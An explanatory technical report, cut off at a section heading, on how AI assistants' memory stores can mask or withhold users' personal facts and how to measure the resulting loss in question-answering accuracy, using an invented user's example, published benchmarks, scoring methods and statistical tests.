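# Masking and withholding personal facts in AI assistants' memory: the cost to later question answering

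## How an assistant's memory works and where personal facts can be held back

The language model behind an AI assistant does not, by itself, carry anything over from one conversation to the next. Assistants with memory save facts about the user in a separate store and give some of them back to the model later. OpenAI added such a feature to ChatGPT in April 2024, according to its 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of commercial assistants, names seven products that now have memory, six of which have it on by default. People mention illnesses, debts and family quarrels while asking for help with something else, so these details can end up in the store. Protecting them means hiding them from someone, and an assistant that lacks a fact may give worse answers.

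Take an invented user, Nadia. Her assistant's memory store, meaning the records it keeps about her between conversations and outside the model's own weights, holds five facts:

- Nadia takes apixaban, a blood thinner, 5 mg twice a day.
- She earns $64,000 a year.
- She lives at 14 Alder Street.
- She has a court date on 12 March.
- She likes vegetarian food.

Some weeks later, Nadia asks three questions. "What dose do I take?" is a recall question because the answer is the protected value itself. "Can I take ibuprofen?" is a reasoning question. The answer need not mention apixaban, but the model must have access to the fact that she takes a blood thinner, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who do. "Suggest a dinner" is unrelated to the prescription and depends only on her taste in food.

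### From conversation to answer

Suppose Nadia first mentions apixaban while asking for help with a letter to her employer. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that would then give a language model her message, the reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. The model picks out facts worth keeping, and for each one the system looks up the ten most similar facts already in the store. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or leaves the store unchanged. Write time is the moment a fact enters the store.

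Memory systems differ in what they store. The system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) keeps the full log of every session as raw material, but it searches only short facts extracted from those logs. Once it has fifty new facts, it merges those that are similar in meaning and close in date. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores linked notes instead. Each note contains the original text and its time, plus keywords, tags and a short description written by a language model. When a new note arrives, the model links it to similar older notes and may update their tags and descriptions to reflect it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT now uses a background process that draws on many past chats and keeps revising a summary of the user.

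One remark can therefore be stored in several places. Nadia's prescription may appear in the log of the chat about the letter, in an extracted fact, in the description of a neighbouring note about her health insurance, and in a summary. Masking only the extracted fact would leave the prescription in the other three.

Users seldom decide what an assistant remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) covers 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from a study of 80 people who donated their chat histories. The users had asked for only 84 of those entries, or 4.1%. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct request. Jarin and colleagues gave five commercial assistants conversations by two invented people, each with about 83 personal attributes, and in one set of conversations never asked the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chat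 history, leaving only the dedicated memory, and counted an attribute as stored if the assistant displayed it or gave it when asked directly. ChatGPT had kept 80.7% of the attributes, and Claude, which kept the fewest of the five, had kept 31.3%. ChatGPT's page for reviewing memories showed only 39.8%. These figures come from free accounts in June and July 2026, and the products change quickly, but on this evidence it is hard to rely on users alone to keep sensitive facts out of memory.

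Read time is when the system fetches stored facts to answer a question. Most research systems search by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can match a question to a record even when they share no words.

The system of Xu and colleagues scores each note by the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the note's embedding m, (q · m) / (|q| |m|). The closer the two embeddings are in direction, the closer the score is to 1. The system ranks all notes by this score and passes the top few, usually ten, to the reader, which is the language model that receives them with the question and writes the answer.

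A search like this makes the prompt much shorter. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, Xu and colleagues needed about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) per question, against about 16,900 when they put the entire conversation in the prompt. But the search doesn't necessarily keep unrelated facts from the reader. A rule that fetches the ten closest notes does so however poor the match, and Nadia's store has only five records, so "Suggest a dinner" would send the reader her court date and salary too. Requiring a minimum score is stricter. The version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph of people, places and relations returns only the relations that score above a set minimum.

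An assistant can also skip the search and place the whole user profile in every prompt. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this simpler method's popularity to models that can take in very long prompts, and its own test uses the method, with an average of 147 personal attributes in front of each task. The reader then always has the prescription, both for the ibuprofen question and when Nadia wants help with a message to her landlord. Whether the message mentions the prescription depends entirely on the reader's judgement.

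Commercial assistants mix the two approaches. Claude keeps a set of topics about the user and can also search past chats by retrieval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it does not search the history for every response.

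### Hiding a fact, or part of it

Masking means replacing a sensitive detail in a record with something that does not reveal it, such as a placeholder. A typed placeholder hides the value but names its kind, as in "Nadia takes [MEDICATION_1], [DOSE_1] twice a day". An untyped placeholder also hides the kind, as in "Nadia takes [MASK_1], [MASK_2] twice a day". Restoration puts the original value back, either on the user's device or from a protected store. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the user's device keeps a private list that pairs each placeholder with its value. When the model in the cloud writes "You take [DOSE_1]", the device replaces the placeholder and shows Nadia "You take 5 mg".

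Generalisation replaces an exact value with a broader one. An exact salary becomes "between $50,000 and $75,000", and apixaban becomes "a blood thinner". Withholding keeps the whole fact from being stored, from reaching the model that writes the answer, or from appearing in the answer.

The choice among these affects Nadia's three questions differently.

| What the reader receives about the prescription | "What dose do I take?" | "Can I take ibuprofen?" | "Suggest a dinner" |
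|---|---|---|---|
| The original record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typed placeholders, with restoration | Yes | General caution only | Yes |
| Untyped placeholders, with restoration | Only if the reader guesses which one is the dose | No | Yes |
| "Nadia takes a blood thinner" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No | Yes |

The table follows from the definitions alone, and real systems can perform worse than it shows. Masking changes a record's text and therefore its embedding, so a search may no longer find the record when a question needs it. Chen and colleagues object to blanket masking for this reason, arguing that it removes cues the system needs to form memories, retrieve them and reason. Answers in the last column can also suffer. If a filter meant to protect Nadia's prescription also removes "vegetarian", she gets a chicken recipe. Such damage to answers that never needed the protected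 value is called collateral loss. It is part of utility loss, the fall in answer quality compared with the same assistant using unprotected memory.

Privacy and usefulness conflict in Nadia's ibuprofen example. A more specific placeholder, such as [BLOOD_THINNER_1], would let the assistant warn her properly, but it would also tell anyone who saw it that she takes a blood thinner. Companies face the same problem when they choose default settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces that Claude would not save sensitive topics unless the user opts in. It gives the example of a gluten allergy, which is health information that an assistant needs when it plans a week of meals. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that the better an agent uses long-term memory to personalise its answers, the more sensitive information it exposes to storage and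 processing in the cloud. Much of what makes memory useful is sensitive, so removing everything sensitive gives up a good part of the benefit.

### Who might see it

Exposure is how much sensitive information a specified observer can see, extract or infer. It depends on the observer because a measure that stops one may not stop another.

The cloud provider runs the reader and usually hosts the store. It receives whatever the user's device sends, so if the device sends the original conversation, the provider sees the personal facts before it can mask them. Chen and colleagues want to hide these facts from the provider, so their method replaces them with placeholders on the device.

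The recipient of an answer may be a person or an online service. Mireshghallah and colleagues base their test on the fact that the same detail can be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. Nadia's prescription belongs in a message to her dentist before an extraction, but not in one to her landlord. This matters more when assistants act on their own. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to outside recipients, using prompts that could draw on its memory. Of the 83 attributes, 59 reached a recipient at least once although nobody had supplied them in the current conversation. They tested only one assistant and present the work as a proof of concept.

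Another user can come across Nadia's facts if the two share an account, or if a company's assistant keeps one memory for many people. Someone can also question an assistant on purpose to extract what it remembers. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested two agents, one for hospital records and one for online shopping, that kept earlier users' requests as examples for later tasks. They recovered private requests from both through the ordinary input channel, without access to the systems' internals. Giving every user a separate memory is only a partial remedy. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) demonstrates extraction from agents with isolated memories through the outside tools that the agents consult.

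A single use of a fact can reveal different things to different observers. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey by Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), gives the example of a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction. The cloud host can see that the assistant consulted its memory. The booking service receives no health information, but it sees the chosen appointment time and may guess the restriction from that. A later session may recover the restriction from a summary.

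### Five points at which to hold a fact back

Facts can first be held back before they are written to the store. A detector, which is a model or a set of rules, looks for sensitive details in the conversation and keeps them out. How sensitive a detail must be to be kept out is a policy decision. By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar topics out of Claude's memory, and some information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, stays out even if the user asks Claude to remember it. Under the default, apixaban would never enter Nadia's store. She would have to mention it again when she asked about ibuprofen, and the provider would still have received the chat where she first mentioned it.

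A system can also replace the stored fact with a placeholder, a broader value or a summary. It then needs to treat linked notes and summaries the same way, since they can contain the traces described earlier. If the system keeps the exact value so that it can be restored, it needs to protect that copy separately.

At retrieval, a filter can hold back personal facts by choosing which records reach the reader model for each question, while leaving the store intact. For example, it can pass on a user's prescription for a question about ibuprofen but withhold it for one about dinner. This limits what a recipient, or someone trying to extract personal facts, can learn from any one answer, because the reader model cannot repeat records it never received. A provider that hosts an unmasked store can still see all the records. A system that puts the whole profile in every prompt has no such filter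 unless its designers add one.

At a later stage, the reader may have the fact but leave it out of the answer. It could tell Nadia to avoid ibuprofen without naming the drug she takes. ChatGPT has a similar option, "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says makes future references less frequent but does not delete the source. The fact then stays private only if the reader keeps leaving it out, even when someone is trying to extract it.

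Deletion comes last, after the fact has been stored and perhaps used for months. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind the memory the assistant made from it. To remove her prescription from ChatGPT, Nadia would have to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then look for the same information in the memory summary, other chats, her uploaded files and any connected mailbox. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days afterward.

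## Measuring how much question answering suffers

To measure how much any of these protections reduces accuracy, a tester builds two memory stores from the same conversations, protects one of them, and counts how many of the same questions the assistant answers correctly with each. The tester keeps everything else fixed, including the model that writes the memories, the model that answers from them, the prompts and the number of records the search returns. For instance, Chen and colleagues tested MemPrivacy on three memory systems (LangMem, Mem0 and Memobase), using GPT-4.1 for both memory and answers wherever the system allowed it.

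If U is the share of questions answered correctly, then

utility loss = U(unprotected) − U(protected).

The tester scores protected answers after restoration, because that is the version the user reads.

A loss of ten points is mild if memory was adding sixty and ruinous if it was adding twelve. So the test needs a third run with no memory at all, in which the reader gets only the question. It will still get some answers right, from general knowledge or by luck, and that score is the floor. The loss can then be expressed as a share of what memory contributed:

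share of memory's benefit lost = [U(unprotected) − U(protected)] / [U(unprotected) − U(no memory)].

A figure of 0% means the protection did not make question answering worse, and 100% means the answers were no better than with memory switched off. The figure can exceed 100% if garbled records mislead the model into wrong answers to questions it would have answered correctly without them.

Chen and colleagues did not include a no-memory run when they compared protection methods. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) included one in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, and their results show why it matters. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 288 everyday tasks and checked whether it revealed a sensitive fact that it could only have inferred by combining several past conversations. The model completed 18.1% of the tasks with the full history and 12.8% with none. Memory therefore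 added about five points on that measure, so a protection method that erased the whole store would have seemed to do little harm. Their graded helpfulness score separates the two conditions much better, at 1.83 out of 3 with the history and 0.94 without.

### A test of 200 questions

Suppose a tester puts 200 questions to an assistant like Nadia's, a mixture of recall, reasoning and unrelated ones. The numbers of correct answers are invented:

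| Run | Recall (60) | Reasoning (60) | Unrelated (80) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48 | 42 | 64 | 154 (77%) |
| Typed placeholders, with restoration | 46 | 24 | 62 | 132 (66%) |
| Full masking | 2 | 18 | 56 | 76 (38%) |
| No memory | 2 | 16 | 32 | 50 (25%) |

With memory, the assistant answers 104 more questions correctly than without it. Full masking loses 78 of those answers, a utility loss of 39 points, or 75% of memory's benefit. Eight of the 78 are collateral loss (the chicken recipes in the previous section). Placeholders lose 22 answers, a utility loss of 11 points, or 21% of the benefit.

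That 21% averages very different results across question types. Of the 22 correct answers lost to placeholders, 18 were to reasoning questions. Memory had added only 26 correct answers on those questions, so placeholders remove 69% of its benefit there and almost none elsewhere. Restoration doesn't help with reasoning questions because it happens after the reader has written its answer.

The headline figure therefore depends on how many questions of each type the tester happened to write. In the table below, the mix of questions changes while the assistant's success rate on each type stays the same.

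| Recall / reasoning / unrelated | Loss from full masking | Loss from typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 / 80 | 39 points (75% of benefit) | 11 points (21%) |
| 90 / 30 / 80 | 44.5 points (78%) | 7 points (12%) |
| 30 / 90 / 80 | 33.5 points (71%) | 15 points (32%) |
| 20 / 20 / 160 | 19.7 points (45%) | 5.3 points (12%) |

Replacing recall questions with reasoning questions makes masking look better and placeholders look worse. Adding questions unrelated to the hidden facts makes both look better. Chen and colleagues tested part of this by varying the share of privacy-related questions from 0% to 100%, and the gap between their method and cruder masking widened as the share rose. But their "privacy-related" category doesn't separate recall from reasoning, the distinction that matters most for placeholders. Reporting results separately for each question type lets readers weight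 them by the mix they expect from their own users.

### Setting the loss against exposure

A reader that refuses every request reveals nothing, so a low exposure figure alone doesn't show that the reader is useful. Yang and colleagues therefore scored disclosure, task completion, helpfulness and refusal on the same answers. Their no-history reader never disclosed the protected fact, but it declined all or part of the request in 53.1% of its answers. They looked for the sensitive values in the memory store, the records that reached the reader, and the answer.

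Measuring utility and exposure in the same runs makes it possible to plot each setting of a system as a point on a chart, with one quantity on each axis. The privacy-utility frontier is the set of points for which no other setting does better on one axis without doing worse on the other.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew such charts by planting random codes in users' past messages and then trying to extract them. With messages stored word for word and Gemma 3 12B as the reader, fetching six records instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly from 0.46 to 0.66 and the share of codes extracted from 0.47 to about 0.90. Changing the number of records only moves the system along its frontier. Improving the trade-off requires a different design, and the paper compares designs by the area under each frontier.

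A frontier holds for only one observer. Suppose that masking and placeholders in the 200-question test rely on the same detector, which misses 6 of every 100 sensitive values. If the worry is that the provider will read exact values, both methods expose the same six, but masking gives 56 fewer correct answers, so masking is the worse choice. If the worry is that the provider will learn Nadia takes medication at all, a placeholder named [MEDICATION_1] reveals that and full masking doesn't, so both methods are on the frontier.

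### Which questions to ask

Published tests of memory use a handful of question sets, and researchers built most of them to find out whether assistants remember, with little or no attention to privacy. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains questions about chats between a user and an assistant. LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), uses long chats between pairs of invented people. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant picks up preferences that users never state outright. Chen and colleagues built MemPrivacy-Bench for MemPrivacy.

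| Set | Conversations | Questions | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | A separate history for each question, about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version | 500 | Seven: facts from the user, facts from the assistant, preferences, several sessions combined, updated facts, dates, and 30 unanswerable questions |
| LoCoMo | 10 | 1,986, of which most tests use 1,540 | 841 single-fact, 282 combining facts, 321 about time, 96 open-domain; most tests drop the adversarial ones |
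| PersonaMem-v2 | 1,000 synthetic users | 5,000 | Unstated preferences, as four-option or open questions |
| MemPrivacy-Bench | 200 synthetic users, 40 of them for testing | 615 | Six: basic memory, time, adversarial, updated facts, implicit inference, combining facts |

LongMemEval is better at revealing collateral loss than direct loss. Wu and colleagues started from a list of 164 user attributes. Most are harmless, such as coupons, podcasts and baking, but a few are sensitive, such as surgery, mental health and immigration. A careful detector would leave most of the answers unmasked, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that it is masking too much. Testers can also help locate the damage by giving the model only the conversations that contain the answer, instead of the full history. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 87.0% when this was done. If a protected assistant's accuracy recovers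 in the same way, masking has probably impaired its search for relevant conversations; otherwise, the model cannot work with the masked text.

LoCoMo's questions refer to people by name, as in "What pets does Melanie have?" If a detector replaces names in the store but not in the question, the search loses its most direct clue, and an assistant can fail on facts that nobody wanted to hide. Questions about time have the same problem when a detector treats dates as sensitive. The commonly used subset, which *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes and *AMA* (2026) breaks down by question type, leaves out 446 adversarial questions. This makes it less useful for testing privacy, because masking may change whether an assistant declines to answer when it lacks the information.

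*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) criticises both LongMemEval and LoCoMo for mixing memory with reasoning, and cites the LoCoMo question "What might John's financial status be?" That question is still useful for testing masking, because answering it requires the meaning of sensitive facts but not their exact values. Neither set labels which questions depend on a sensitive detail, so a tester has to add those labels.

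LoCoMo's answer key also contains errors. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found that 99 of the 1,540 entries (6.4%) were wrong, including 24 that credit a statement to the wrong speaker, so a perfect assistant would score about 93.6%. *LazyMem* (2026) reports 19 bad entries in a sample of 314, or about 6%. These errors affect protected and unprotected runs alike, so they distort the measured loss less than the scores themselves, but they still add noise.

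Jiang and colleagues included addresses, phone numbers and API keys in the PersonaMem-v2 conversations on the understanding that a responsible assistant would not use them for personalisation. Masking them should therefore not lower accuracy, and any fall is a side effect. The set also covers health and therapy preferences, where masking may remove information the answer needs. Each question has four options, so guessing scores roughly 25%. The three unprotected systems that Chen and colleagues tested on 563 of these questions scored between 51% and 55%, so even a method that reduced the assistant to guessing would lower accuracy by only about 30 points. The largest drop they report for MemPrivacy with its own detector is 1.6 points, or about 6% of what memory added above guessing in that system.

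MemPrivacy-Bench is the only one of the four made for this purpose. Its questions cover basic attributes, preferences and sensitive details in balanced numbers. About 81% of the messages in its test portion contain a sensitive detail, against 22% in the sample from PersonaMem-v2, which Chen and colleagues consider closer to real use, so MemPrivacy-Bench works as a stress test. Chen and colleagues give their main results as totals over all six question types, so these results don't show whether the lost answers cluster in implicit inference, as the 18 reasoning answers do in the invented example.

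Newer sets fill some of the gaps. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) sorts 5,400 queries from 100 synthetic users by whether the task needs preferences, private details or both, and whether the user consents to the use of private details. This comes nearest to the split between protected and unrelated questions. However, the queries come from only 270 distinct wordings, and the scoring compares two systems' answers side by side, so it gives no accuracy figure for the loss formula. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds questions like Nadia's about ibuprofen. For example, a user who once mentioned adopting a rescue dog later asks what pet food to buy. Assistants got much worse at these questions as conversations grew longer, while plain recall held up. Masking can cause little further loss on questions the unprotected assistant already fails. According to penfieldlabs, the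 set also carries over all 1,540 LoCoMo questions with their errors.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses profiles built from anonymised activity on six real platforms instead of invented users, and measures both personalisation and over-personalisation. *MemCut* (2026) tests forgetting on request, using 456 hand-written secrets.

### How scoring misreads a protected answer

The usual methods for scoring answers were designed for assistants that either know a fact or don't, but protected assistants also produce placeholders, vague answers and refusals. If the question is "What dose do I take?" and the reference answer is "5 mg twice a day", exact match gives a point only for that same string. Word-overlap F1 is twice the number of words shared by the answer and the reference, divided by the total number of words in both.

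| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You take 5 mg of apixaban in the morning and again at night" | Yes | 0 | 0.22 |
| "2.5 mg twice a day" | No | 0 | 0.80 |
| "[DOSE_1] twice a day" | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| "I don't have that information" | No | 0 | 0 |

Exact match gives the one good answer the same score as the three bad ones. Word overlap ranks the good answer third, behind a wrong dose and a placeholder that the device failed to restore. Published results show the same problem. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reports a heavy F1 penalty for an answer that correctly listed a woman's two cats and a dog but added the animals' names. In Chen and colleagues' results for LangMem, masking only passwords and other credentials lowered judged accuracy from 65.4% to 65.3%, while BLEU-1, another word-overlap score, rose from 20.9 to 22.3.

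Exact match works for multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single letter. But Chen and colleagues' prompt told the answering model to pick the best option, so it could not answer "I don't know". An assistant that has lost the fact has to guess, and is correct about a quarter of the time.

Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words, using the same cosine as a memory search. Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its cosine with the reference passed 0.50, or if it contained all the reference's content words. Under a threshold that loose, "You take a medication twice a day" could well pass, and 5 mg and 50 mg would probably score much alike. Lenient scoring can hide losses in this way, but in their experiment it showed a larger loss than a stricter check on facts. Storing key facts instead of full messages lowered Gemma's score by about 5 points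 with the similarity measure and by 0 to 2 points with the stricter check.

Most recent work uses a language model to judge answers. On 100 LoCoMo answers, *REMem* (2026) found that a model judge's scores correlated with a person's at 0.83, compared with 0.55 for F1 and 0.42 for BLEU-1. Wu and colleagues report over 97% agreement between their judge and human experts. A model judge is therefore the best of these methods for ordinary answers.

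How protected answers score depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The LoCoMo judge prompt reproduced in *ERSkill* (2026) tells the model to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic". "You take [DOSE_1]" meets that standard even though the dose is masked. When penfieldlabs tested a judge using published LoCoMo prompts, the judge accepted 62.81% of deliberately wrong answers that were vague but on topic. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

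This could wipe out a measured loss almost completely. In the 200-question test, the true scores were 77% unprotected and 38% under full masking. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer. Suppose also that the unprotected assistant's errors are specific, so that 11% of them pass, while the masked assistant's errors are vague, so that 63% of them pass. The measured scores are then

unprotected: 0.77 + 0.11 × 0.23 = 79.5%

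masked: 0.38 + 0.63 × 0.62 = 77.1%

and a loss of 39 points shrinks to less than 2.5. Real masked answers will include refusals and placeholders that a judge may reject, so this is close to a worst case. It is still a good reason to distrust any small loss that comes with a generous judge.

A stricter prompt helps, such as the one used by Chen and colleagues, which has three grades and fails an answer that contains nothing from the reference. But judges are least reliable when giving partial credit. In *A-TMA* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 93% of answers when the only grades were acceptable and unacceptable, and on 80% when "partially correct" was a separate grade. Many of the disputed answers had the main point but lacked a necessary qualifier. Generalisation produces this kind of answer, such as "a blood thinner" where the reference is "apixaban".

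Refusals distort scores in a different way. LongMemEval has 30 questions to which "I don't know" is the right response, and an assistant that has lost its whole memory can get all of them right by refusing to answer. Testers should score those questions separately. For the rest, they should record whether each failed answer was wrong, vague, refused or an unrestored placeholder, because a wrong dose can hurt Nadia, while a refusal only means she has to check the packet. They should also check the judge against human marks specifically on protected answers.

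### When a small gap is noise

Suppose a new method gets 152 of 200 questions right, against 154 without protection. That is a loss of one percentage point, but another 200 questions of the same kind might have given a gain.

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such sample to another. For a score p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3 points here. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, four times the observed gap.

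Since both runs use the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Questions that are hard for both assistants cancel out, which leaves only the questions whose result changed. If the protected assistant misses 8 questions that the unprotected one got right, and correctly answers 6 that the unprotected one got wrong, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.9 points. An exact McNemar test gives the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 6. That probability is 79%, so there is no evidence of a loss.

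This test requires the numbers of correct answers lost and gained, not just the difference between them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with LangMem, typed placeholders lowered the score on MemPrivacy-Bench by 1.3 points, or eight answers out of 615. If the assistant lost 20 correct answers and gained 12, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. If it lost eight and gained none, chance would do so less than 1% of the time. They report no error bars, so either is possible. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the losses of 17 to 42 points that they found with full masking.

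Failing to find a loss also doesn't show that there is none. The 95% interval around the one-point loss runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.7. Showing that a method is harmless requires choosing a tolerable loss beforehand, say two points, and then checking that the whole interval stays below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to other changes in models' behaviour. If 7% of answers change between runs, as in this example, distinguishing a one-point loss from zero takes about 2,700 independent questions.

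Questions about the same person are not independent, which increases the standard error further. If a detector misreads Nadia's prescription, the assistant may get every question about it wrong. With m questions per person and a correlation of r between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). MemPrivacy-Bench has about 15 questions per test user, so a correlation of 0.1 would make the standard error about one and a half times what it would be if the questions were independent. LoCoMo has 154 questions per conversation, and the same correlation would make it about four times as large. The value of 0.1 is a guess, but *evalci* (2026) cites a case from other evaluations, involving repeated sampling of the same items, in which accounting for this grouping more than tripled the standard error.

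The usual remedy is to resample whole people instead of single questions. This means drawing 40 users at random from the 40, with repeats allowed, recomputing the loss, doing this thousands of times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Yang and colleagues resample whole cases this way. They also use exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, since some will look significant by luck. Even resampling is unreliable with only ten conversations, as in LoCoMo.

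Finally, results vary between runs, because a reader may answer the same question differently and a memory system may store different facts from the same chat. Yang and colleagues ran each case three times, starting from an empty store. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends resampling answers to reduce this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model that gets half of 164 questions right has a standard error of 4 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers cuts the error of a comparison to between 1 and 2 points. A check that needs fewer runs is to test the unprotected assistant twice. If its two scores differ by a point, a one-point loss under protection is only weak evidence that protection reduces accuracy.

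## Deciding which details are sensitive and finding them

Comparing a protected assistant with an unprotected one requires deciding which details are sensitive and using a detector to find them in ordinary conversation. The choice of detector can matter more than the decision about what is sensitive. In one experiment, an assistant scored 68% with one detector and 32% with another under the same masking policy.

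### Three ways to decide

The simplest policy is a fixed list of identifying data, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses. It is easy to check, and software can find many of the items by their form alone. Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 for masking personal data, uses eight such categories. A basic list would protect Nadia's address but not her prescription or salary, since neither identifies her. Legal definitions can be too broad or too narrow to solve this. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, personal data is any information about an identifiable person, which would cover even Nadia's taste for vegetarian food. The law's narrower "special categories" include health, religion and politics but not income.

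A second approach ranks details by the harm they could do. Chen and colleagues use four levels in MemPrivacy:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PL1 | Preferences, habits and moods that neither identify anyone nor do much harm | A liking for science-fiction films |
| PL2 | Details that can identify or trace someone, alone or in combination | A mobile number |
| PL3 | Details that could seriously damage someone's health, safety, finances or reputation | A diagnosis of mild depression |
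| PL4 | Secrets that let whoever holds them into an account or system at once | A verification code |

MemPrivacy never masks PL1, and the user chooses how many of the other levels to mask. Under the guidelines, spending 86 yuan at a supermarket is not private, but spending 1,800 yuan on a checkup at a fertility clinic is PL3. Being under pressure lately is PL1, while a severe anxiety disorder is PL3. In doubtful cases the detector should pick the higher level, which favours privacy over usefulness.

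A harm level stays the same whoever receives the detail. Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, rejects this. On her account, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting, which depend on who is sharing what, about whom, with whom and on what terms. Mireshghallah and colleagues built their test on this idea. The three approaches treat Nadia's facts differently (the levels are a reading of Chen and colleagues' guidelines):

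| Fact | On a basic list? | Level | Appropriate for | Inappropriate for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives at 14 Alder Street | Yes | PL2 | A courier | A stranger on a forum |
| Takes apixaban | No | PL3 | Her dentist | Her landlord |
| Earns $64,000 | No | PL3 | A mortgage lender | Her dentist |
| Has a court date | No | PL3 | Her lawyer | A recruiter |
| Likes vegetarian food | No | PL1 | A dinner host | Hardly anyone |

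Contextual integrity best explains why people object to some disclosures and not others, but it is hard to apply when a fact is being stored. When Nadia mentions apixaban, the system can't predict that three weeks later she will ask for help with a message to her landlord. A filter that runs before storage therefore has to use a list of sensitive details or a set of sensitivity levels. Rules about recipients are more practical when the system fetches records or checks an answer, because the recipient is known by then.

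### What real memories contain

The 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* came from 65 of the 80 people who donated their data. GPT-4o labelled each entry using the GDPR's definitions and found personal data in 28% and special-category data in 7%. Health was the most common special category, appearing in 61% of the special-category entries, or about 4% of all entries. Yet 35% of participants had at least one health entry, so a filter for health information would change few entries but affect many people. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

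About half the entries (52%) describe the user's state of mind. Most of these concern wishes, goals or preferences, but some are more intimate. One records that a user has been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. MemPrivacy's guidelines place emotions without a diagnosis in PL1, so even its strictest policy would probably leave this entry readable.

A larger audit also found that most memories are ordinary. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 entries from 766 users, and about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. The serious exceptions include 23 entries with medical details, one of which lists six drugs with most of their doses, and two entries with a password or access token word for word. Another person's identifying details, such as a child's name and age, appeared in 703 entries. Those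 people did not agree to have their details stored and have no way of knowing that they are. Garimella describes the work as a first pass that still needs manual checking.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have chosen different defaults. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, OpenAI told users in its memory FAQ in January 2026 that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless they asked. OpenAI has since removed that assurance from the FAQ, which now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, but the assurance remains on another help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*. The warning is the safer guide for users, since both audits found health details among memory entries that ChatGPT had mostly written unprompted.

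Anthropic keeps sensitive subjects out of Claude's memory by default. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, and Claude deletes those items if the user later turns the setting off. Even with the setting on, Claude doesn't save criminal history or financial account numbers. If Nadia's court date concerns a criminal charge, she may have to keep reminding Claude of it.

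Google's stated policy addresses the use of sensitive data more than its storage. Woodward (2026) announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini would aim to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but would discuss such data if the user asked. According to a copy of Google's privacy notice on ConductAtlas, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats while its Memory setting is on. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google began in November 2026 to give US subscribers a summary where they can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers.

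Google's rule is closer to contextual integrity than Anthropic's, because whether a fact is acceptable depends on who raises it. It is also harder to predict. For example, Nadia doesn't mention her prescription when she asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and it isn't obvious whether bringing it up would answer her question or count as a proactive assumption about her health.

### How a detector works

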